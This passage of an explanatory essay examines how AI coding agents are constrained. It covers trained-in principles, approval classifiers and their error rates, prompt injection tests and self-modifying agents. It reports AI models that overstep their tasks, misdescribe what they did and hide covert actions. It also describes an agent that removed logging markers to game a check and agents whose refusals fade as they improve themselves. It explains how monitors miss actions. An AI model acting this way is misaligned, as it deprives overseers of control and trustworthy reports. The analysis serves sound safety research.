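Even then, the judgement doesn't have to come from the machine. Susan and Michael Anderson, two contributors to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, would keep people involved in decisions where people disagree about the ethics. Ben Byford, another contributor, replies in effect that people are often too slow. His main example is a driverless car whose passenger can't take over in time. Software agents face some decisions that can't wait for a person and others that can. For example, an agent cleaning a laptop can usually move doubtful files to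 another drive and ask about them in the morning.

The case for letting a machine judge for itself is strongest when harm depends on context that no available test captures, doing nothing is also harmful, and nobody can answer in time. Suppose a privacy law requires the company to erase a customer's records by midnight, and the agent finds a letter suggesting that some of them may be evidence in a lawsuit. If the lawyers have gone home, the agent has to decide what the letter covers and which mistake would be worse. Most unforeseen situations do not meet all three conditions, so the need for such judgement is much narrower than the original argument claimed. Even in this example, a fixed rule could help by making the agent keep a sealed copy, if the law allows one.

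## How well do constraints that judge work in today's coding systems?

Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on machine judgement well beyond the rare cases where nothing else would work. They train their models to handle situations that the instructions leave open, and they use separate models to check agents' actions and code. Both companies have published error rates for some of these judges, and outside researchers have tested a few on harder cases.

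### Judgement trained into the model

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says developers can guide a model by teaching it clear rules and decision procedures, or by cultivating good judgement and values that it applies in context. Anthropic mostly chose judgement, partly because broad principles may help a model handle cases that no rule anticipated. It compares this to trusting an experienced professional instead of handing them a checklist.

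The constitution also argues that training Claude on a narrow rule might affect its behaviour more broadly. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even if that wouldn't help the person. Claude might also learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, and carry that habit into unrelated work.

Anthropic sets a few absolute limits for Claude, called hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic thinks such limits make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, though it accepts that people or models can apply them badly in unanticipated situations. The constraints restrict only what Claude itself does, so it can satisfy all of them at once by refusing, just as an agent that changes nothing satisfies every don't-disturb rule. Although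 their wording is fixed, no operating system enforces them, and how reliably Claude follows them depends on its training.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, explains that Anthropic trained earlier models on a shorter list of principles, using automated feedback to reward outputs that fitted the list and penalise those that didn't. The 2026 constitution also gives reasons for its principles. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses it to create synthetic training data. For instance, Claude can write conversations in which part of the constitution is relevant and rank possible replies by how well they fit it. Training on this data changes the model's parameters, so the finished model can apply the principles without being given the document each time.

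A commentator in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* doubts that any of this makes Claude safe or even predictable. He objects to Anthropic's hope that Claude will "understand and ideally agree with" its limits, which he reads as an invitation to debate. The worry is fair for any limit that depends on agreement, since a clever enough argument might undo it. Anthropic says Claude should keep to the hard constraints even when it can't rebut an argument against them. But none of those constraints covers wedding photographs, so Claude has to use judgement there.

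OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, first published in 2024, relies more on ranking instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and lower-ranked instructions can change only the defaults that higher ones leave open. This ranking helps when two people's instructions conflict, but less when nobody gave an instruction and the model must infer what people would want. Under a provision added in 2025, models should also act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

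OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to train some models to reason about written policies. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, works through how the policy applies, and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results. OpenAI then trains the first model to produce the highest-scoring reasoning and answers without being shown the policy. Further training rewards answers that the second model judges to comply with the policy.

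In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used this method to teach two models a short policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

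The effect of Claude's constitution is harder to measure, because a released model also reflects the rest of its training. In the *CheatBench* study, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated about four times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic released both in September 2026, long after it published the constitution. Whatever caused the difference, the constitution alone wasn't enough to make a model work honestly.

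### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

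Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding work without help, but did worse on alignment tests. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "lazy" behaviour when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy.

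Any constraint that judges can make the same two errors. A model that stops at every obstacle raises false alarms, and one that pushes past them all will sometimes do something nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a more capable model can be worse at telling which obstacles should stop it, or at least more willing to risk an unauthorised action. People caught the problem before release, though Jain described the shortfall without giving an error rate. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision, offered no new date and said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

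### A separate model that approves actions

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. Auto mode gives the decision to another model. It works in three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
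2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material and reasons at length before deciding. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules, such as one against irreversible destruction, and some exceptions. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

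Suppose the developer with the full laptop uses auto mode, and the agent proposes its program for deleting large, old files. The classifier receives her request, "Free up some disk space", and the proposed command. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve the command. It also doesn't receive the list of files, because text planted in a file could mislead it, so it can't detect that the wedding photographs are among them. It should still block the program, because she never agreed to a mass deletion.

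Anthropic tested the full system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the system missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 9% to 30% if the system missed nine cases. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

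OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer but runs in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval only when it needs to cross the boundary. A separate agent then approves the request or denies it with a reason. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the coding agent was overeager and approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand.

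### When harmful actions are rare

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it blocks an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a judge misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct.

The table repeats the calculation with published rates. The figure of 10 harmful actions is still invented, and the published rates come from different sets of cases, so the results are only a rough guide.

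| Judge | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Auto mode, quick stage only (6.6% missed, 8.5% false alarms) | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages (17% missed, 0.4% false alarms) | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| Codex's reviewer (9.7% missed, 0.9% false alarms) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 59% |

Auto mode's slower stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets one more harmful action through. Codex's figures look much better mainly because of the sandbox. In an example Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the reviewer had only 720 to judge. The calculation assumes that all 10 harmful actions were among those 720. A fixed constraint can thus make a judging one more accurate in practice by leaving it far fewer harmless actions to misjudge.

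The reviewer denied seven of the 720 real requests. If it typically denies 0.9% of harmless requests, about six of those seven denials would be mistakes. However, that rate counts every denial of a request the user approved as a mistake, and users approve some requests they shouldn't.

False alarms are less of a problem when the agent deals with them. A person who received 40 mistaken warnings might start to ignore all warnings, but an agent can try another approach. In OpenAI's example, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

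Retries can also give an overeager agent more chances to get a harmful action past the classifier. Auto mode hands control to a person after three denials in a row. If an agent proposed three harmful versions of the same action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure could be lower, since similar versions will often trigger the same rule. Anthropic also instructs the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block.

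### Compared with people clicking "approve"

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced plans in October to extend it to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, where the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

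The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than someone working on her own database, so the experiment may underestimate how careful people are with files they value. It also measured only whether testers missed dangerous commands, so a tester who blocked every command, including the safe ones, would have scored 100%.

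Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

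Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Codex's reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which may block more attacks.

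### Harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but its exact limits were easy to get wrong. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while similar jobs belonging to other people were running. The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised ones.

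Many of these actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project's list of those files instead. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check, so these edits went through. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the allowed ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. The test also shows how much the proportion of correct blocks depends on the share of actions that are harmful. Here 142 of the 253 actions were unauthorised, and 27 of auto mode's 49 blocks (55%) were correct, compared with 17% in the table, even though the classifier made far more errors. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as the project's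 current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

Sometimes the text of a command isn't enough to judge it. "make clean" normally deletes files that a program can rebuild, but what it does depends on a file called the Makefile, which could make it delete the source code instead. For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command did hidden damage. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it.

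When Wu and colleagues gave a language model the whole conversation and asked it to approve commands, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked commands in 61.8% of the harmless versions of those tasks. It treated the command as risky but could not tell the two versions apart. When it first predicted what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked commands in 61.8% of the harmless versions.

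Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It gives the approving model a short report of what changed, then keeps or reverses the changes based on that model's decision. Harm still occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Weld and Etzioni had assumed that their agent knew every effect of an action, and Caper detects some of those effects by trying the action out.

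A written policy doesn't make up for this missing information. Wu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges requests against a policy its user supplies. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks when it checked the commands, compared with 71.6% when nothing did. The rate was also 62.7% with auto mode, but the test used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use.

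These tasks favour Caper, because Wu and colleagues built them around hidden effects. The gap was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark that covers a wider range of dangers, where the harm rate was 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% for auto mode. Caper can also miss a program that behaves differently the next time it runs, or one that detects the test environment.

### Reviewing code changes

Other judges read the code an agent has written before anyone adds it to a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a reviewer that checks every proposed change at OpenAI. It works better when it can read the whole project than when it receives only the changed lines. OpenAI chose to let it miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. According to ZenML (2025), OpenAI's programmers changed their code after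 52.7% of its comments. This is good evidence that many comments are useful, but it does not measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

Studies of public projects are less encouraging. In *Why Code Review Agents Produce 60% Noise*, Vaughan (2026) summarises one in which projects accepted 68.37% of the proposed changes that only people reviewed and 45.20% of those that only AI agents reviewed. This doesn't establish that the agents reviewed badly, because people may have ignored the less promising proposals. Acceptance rates don't measure review quality either, since a good reviewer should get bad changes rejected. Vaughan also describes a study of 1.02 million changes across 207 projects, which found that faster review wasn't necessarily better.

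*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports error rates for an automated checker that examines code without running it. The checker caught 76% of faulty programs but also flagged half of the sound ones. Looser settings cut the false-alarm rate to 20%, but the checker then caught only 42% of the faulty programs. Many of its false alarms were about code that worked but didn't handle unexpected errors, and those warnings might be more useful to a bank than to a hobbyist. A rival method that runs tests had a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. As with Caper, observing what the code does seems to help more than inspecting it more strictly.

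### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

Companies often use closely related models to write code and to check it. Trębacz notes that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are part of the same Codex model, and Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The writer's and checker's mistakes may not be independent, as was the case with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

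Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model puts a serious fault in 1 of every 100 changes. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's and it misses 10% of faults, a serious fault will get through in 1 of every 1,000 changes. If the reviewer shares the model's misunderstandings and misses half of its faults, one will get through in 1 of every 200. A company that measured its reviewer on faults written by people could easily expect the first rate and get the second.

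Auto mode hides the writer's explanations from the judging model, which prevents the writer from persuading it, but both models can still share a misunderstanding. If neither knows that the lawyers have put a table under a legal hold, both will think it is safe to delete.

Having another company's model review the code might help. Vaughan (2026) reports on a study of 248,641 proposed changes in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on code written by their own product than on code written by another company's product. The reviewers may overlook their own product's faults, but they may also make fewer pointless comments on its code.

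Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem, because they may find the same cases difficult. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode had blocked.

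## Can constraints hold when a system rewrites its own code?

Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer both check an agent that isn't supposed to edit them. A self-modifying agent may be able to edit its own constraints, and it could remove one without trying to escape it. Suppose the developer's clean-up agent looks for a second copy of each file before deleting it, and this check takes up most of its running time. Removing the check would make the agent faster, so the new version would score better on any test that measures only speed and free space.

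### Proving each change first

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, presents it as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement.

One part of the machine does its ordinary job while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and surroundings, along with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. It looks for a proof that switching to some new code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches to that code. The new code can replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

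A Gödel machine would keep a constraint only as far as its utility function rewards keeping it. If the function heavily penalizes losing a photograph, the penalty strongly favors keeping the check for second copies. If the function rewards only speed and free space, the machine could prove that dropping the check is an improvement. The axioms also have to be true, since every proof depends on them.

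### The Löbian obstacle

Proofs become harder if the new code will also act on proofs. Suppose the clean-up agent deletes a file only after proving, in a logical system T, that the file has a copy. It considers switching to a faster version of itself that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can prove that the new version will delete a file only if T proves that the file has a copy. To conclude that the new version is safe, it also needs this statement for every file:

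If T proves that the file has a copy, then the file has a copy.

T can't prove this statement in general, even though it looks trivial. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if a system like T proves "if T proves S, then S", it also proves S. If T could prove the statement above for every file, it would therefore prove that every file has a copy, even the files that have none. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that all its proofs are correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, because it prevents an agent from approving a successor that reasons in the same way.

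The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, which T may be able to prove sound. But that successor would need a still weaker logic for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. The agent could instead check each of the successor's deletions itself, but then it would gain little from having a successor. Researchers have since found partial solutions, some of which assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs.

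The obstacle concerns only whether a successor's reasoning will always be right. An agent may still be able to prove that its successor's code compares every write with the boundary of the cache folder, because this doesn't depend on T being sound about everything else. A checker that never changes also avoids the problem. In Necula's proof-carrying code, the same small checker examines the proof that comes with each new program and never has to prove anything about itself. People need separate reasons to trust that checker, but not new ones for each version of the agent.

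### When an agent would keep its goals

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it. Tom Everitt and colleagues tested this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), comparing three kinds of agent that value the future differently. The table applies the paper's definitions to an agent whose goal is to free disk space.

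| Kind of agent | How it values the future | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | Replace its goal with one that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without considering that its actions may change its later behaviour | Overwrite the file that stores its goal while clearing the disk |
| Realistic | By its present goal, after predicting how a changed version would behave | Keep its goal, because a version with an easier one would free less space |

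Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, even if that goal is bad, but not necessarily that it keeps its constraints. If the goal counts only gigabytes, a realistic agent has a reason to keep that goal and remove a rule that protects photographs. It would keep the rule only if protecting the photographs were part of the goal.

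The result also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed in 2021 that if an agent sometimes chooses slightly worse actions, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially. The theorem applies only loosely to coding agents, because they have no written utility function. Their goals depend on their training, their instructions and, if they rewrite themselves, the tests used to select rewrites.

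### Test scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool might seem certain to help, for example, but a tool that suits one model can confuse another. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result. It starts with one simple coding agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

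1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Only the code around the language model changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One useful change let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another had it attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer. The improvements also helped when Zhang and colleagues substituted a different model.

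The researchers ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behaviour. But the scores measured only coding ability, so an agent's score would not have fallen if the agent had lost a constraint that no coding problem tested.

Engineers could use test scores to judge whether a rewrite is useful and still require a proof that each version obeys a few fixed constraints. Proving that a rewrite still checks the location of every write is much easier than proving that it will make the agent a better programmer.

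### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to correct a fault. The model in their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a convincing record of running a program's tests when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent attempted three problems and could score up to 2.

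Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the check. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checking function relied on those markers, so the model could keep inventing tool calls undetected.

The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents during self-modification. They found that this kind of gaming was more common when the function was visible, though they don't give rates. But a check outside the agent's reach can still fail if the agent controls the evidence. This one failed because it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced.

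The agent that scored 1.67 is also evidence that self-modification can reduce a fault when the score measures that fault reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such systems could learn to build better safeguards for themselves. But a safety score has the same weaknesses as any other score.

### Rewriting the part that rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turned its test results into a proposed improvement, which people had written and designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. A hyperagent contains one component that does tasks and another that modifies the whole program, including itself.

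The results suggest that agents can get better at improving themselves. Over 50 rounds, the original modifying component barely improved the grading of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. One that had already evolved on two other tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training robots, did much better at improving the grading. Hyperagents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

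The starting agent scored zero at predicting acceptances because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of its rise to 71% came from learning the format. On the two original jobs, the hyperagents did not score significantly better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each job by hand. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

In the main experiments, they kept the tests, the language model and the method of choosing parents outside the agents' control. They accept that a fully self-referential system could change all three. But an agent that could change its own tests could raise its score by making them easier. The agent that removed the markers did something similar, though less directly.

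Engineers can stop a system from editing its code above a chosen level and still let it improve considerably. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system with three layers. The lowest plays text-based games, the next rewrites the lowest, and the top rewrites the middle layer's strategy. The top layer's own code is frozen, and the agent doesn't control the scoring or the choice of test problems. Progress scores rose by 39 percentage points on one set of games and 33 on another, but didn't improve on a game that was too hard for the model.

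### Ouroboros

These experiments ended after a set number of rounds, and their agents worked only on test problems. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps changing its own tools, prompts and core code while people use it. The longest-running copy, Hope, has been talking to people since February 2026 by email and voice and on platforms such as Telegram and Discord. People can report faults or suggest features, but Hope decides which changes to make.

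When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, for example, Hope traced the cause and added a check for duplicates. It also repaired its self-review, which had been failing because it tried to read more material than the model could accept. Hope changed how the review chooses which files to read. The repair was useful, but it also means the agent has rewritten part of a process meant to examine it.

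Each proposed change to the code goes through a fixed sequence, starting with simple automatic checks. The software then computes a fingerprint of the change, a short string that will differ if anyone alters the text. A panel of language models reviews the change and can block it, and a review by too few models doesn't count as approval. Finally, the software computes the fingerprint again and abandons the change if the two don't match. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one change and then making another.

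The reviewers judge changes against a written constitution, which the system rereads from disk for every task. Ordinary tools can't edit it. It permits Hope to rewrite its code, its prompts and a description of its identity, but not to delete or demote the first five principles. It also forbids any code, prompt or argument from delaying the operator's stop command.

The controls are not all equally far from the code that Hope edits:

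| Control | Where it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A supervisor program that acts before the agent handles the message | The supervisor controlling every process the agent has started |
| Spending limit | Outside the agent, which can't raise it with its ordinary tools | The security of the operator's private channel |
| Constitution | A protected file | Models interpreting it correctly |
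| Review panel | Review code in the same repository as the rest of the agent | Reviewers noticing changes that would weaken review |

The owner chooses how much the agent may change. In "light" mode it can't edit its own repository. In "advanced" mode it can make ordinary edits, but not to the protected files. In "pro" mode it can also edit protected files if a panel of reviewers approves. That panel could approve a change that makes later panels less strict.

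By 6 August 2026 Hope had run for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself, nearly seven a day. The agent wrote about 94% of them. Reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of the changes they examined, so they weren't approving changes automatically. But this figure doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from ordinary bugs or measure how many bad changes got through. It may also be higher than the rate for the whole period. Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to change itself, so if each of the 1,085 changes came from one attempt, reviewers blocked only about 29% overall.

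Razzhigaev and colleagues report that no recorded episode involved resistance to shutdown. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Hope accepts being shut down. The stop command doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so an agent that wanted to resist would have to prepare in advance, perhaps by changing code elsewhere. In one incident, nearly all of a working copy of the code was deleted, and the system's existing rescue mechanism activated before the operator's reset. Code that protects an agent's work from accidental deletion might also protect it from deliberate deletion, which is a good reason to keep the power to halt the system in a separate supervisor.

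The study follows one line of development, so it can't show how often other copies would lose their controls. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share blind spots with the agent, and that the cheaper of two review settings skips an examination of the whole codebase. They also found that some earlier test runs could put files on the operator's real desktop because the runs had inherited the operator's home folder. Later runs use separate folders, which fixed the observed problem, but complete isolation would still need a stronger sandbox. The system's own developers wrote the account, using records that Hope helped to supply. Their strong benchmark results don't show whether the controls hold, because they switched self-modification off for those tests.

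### Safety lost through ordinary improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves without anyone trying to corrupt them. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code. With the notes added to its instructions and the model itself unchanged, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

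Another experiment let software search for a better workflow, the sequence of steps that an agent follows. After 20 rounds, refusals had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nobody had removed a safeguard. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and selected the best. This selection step improved ordinary code, but on malicious requests it tended to pick the more detailed and therefore more harmful answer.

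Some systems lost safety gradually and others suddenly. Models that trained themselves on their own coding problems became steadily less safe. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then gave one unreasonable customer a refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed by round 60.

Shao and colleagues tried several simple remedies. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. Adding a safety instruction at the selection step raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

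These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the processes that improved the agents did not reward safety. An agent's willingness to refuse a malicious request also differs from its ability to avoid deleting the wrong table during legitimate work. But the experiments are good evidence that learned judgement can weaken as a side effect of useful changes. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that poisoned benchmarks led some self-modifying agents to write insecure code in later, ordinary work, often even after further training rounds on clean tests.

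### Small risks over many changes

A small risk per change can add up over Hope's 1,085 changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of changes would weaken a constraint and reviewers miss one in ten of those. Each change then has a 0.1% chance of weakening a constraint unnoticed. If the chances are independent, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.999^1085, or about 66%. After a year at the same pace, it would be about 91%.

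To keep the probability over 1,085 changes below 5%, the risk per change would have to be less than about 1 in 21,000. To confirm a rate that low, developers would need to examine around 63,000 changes (by the rule of three) without finding an unnoticed failure, which would take nearly 26 years at Hope's pace.

The chances are unlikely to be independent. If reviewers share a blind spot, failures will tend to occur together. The chance of at least one failure could then be lower than 66%, but a system with one failure would probably have several. A change that weakens the review process is worse, since it makes every later failure more likely. The risk per change also increases if weakening a constraint improves the score, because the search will then tend to keep changes that weaken it. But many changes, such as Hope's check for duplicate messages, have little to do with any constraint.

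Developers can limit how long a weakness lasts. If people compared the constraints with the original versions after every 50 changes and restored anything weaker, the chance that a constraint is weaker at any given moment would stay below 5%, even with the 0.1% risk. The comparison has to be with the original because, if each version only had to be nearly as safe as the one before, a long series of small losses could pass unnoticed. The law on FDA change plans prevents this kind of drift.

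Changing the agent less often also helps. Zhou and colleagues observe that an agent that adopts a change early can respond to fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader testing but delays the benefit.

### Inside or outside the editable code

Wallach wanted moral restraints to be integral to a system's foundations, but when an agent can rewrite its foundations, the evidence favours keeping the most important constraints outside them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that a guardrail becomes one more thing to optimise if it is part of the structure that an agent can modify. The agent that removed the markers is a small example. An ordinary rewrite doesn't pose this risk to a sandbox run by the operating system, because each new version of the agent runs inside the same boundary as the last. The calculation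 for 1,085 changes therefore doesn't apply to the sandbox in the same way.

Repeated rewrites are also a problem for a constraint outside the system, because each new version may find a hole that was always there. Ofria's self-copying programs got past two versions of his filter without editing either. A constraint that was adequate for the first version of a system may also be too weak for a much more capable one, so people have to keep testing it against the current version.

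Fixed constraints outside the agent also miss context, such as the lawsuit that made an old database table matter. One compromise is to put a judging model outside the agent, with instructions the agent can't edit and evidence it didn't write. The judge can still make mistakes, but the agent's changes can't weaken it directly. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

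The choice of language model needs the same protection. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to select its own model could switch to one that is more capable or refuses less. The switch could change how the agent applies every principle in its constitution, even though the text stays the same. They therefore treat a change of model as something to audit, not an ordinary decision for the agent.

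A frozen constraint may also contain mistakes or go out of date. If the company's lawyers adopt a new label for tables under a legal hold, an outside rule that checks for the old label will let the agent delete those tables until a person updates the rule. An agent that could edit the rule might fix it within minutes, but the same permission would let the agent remove it.
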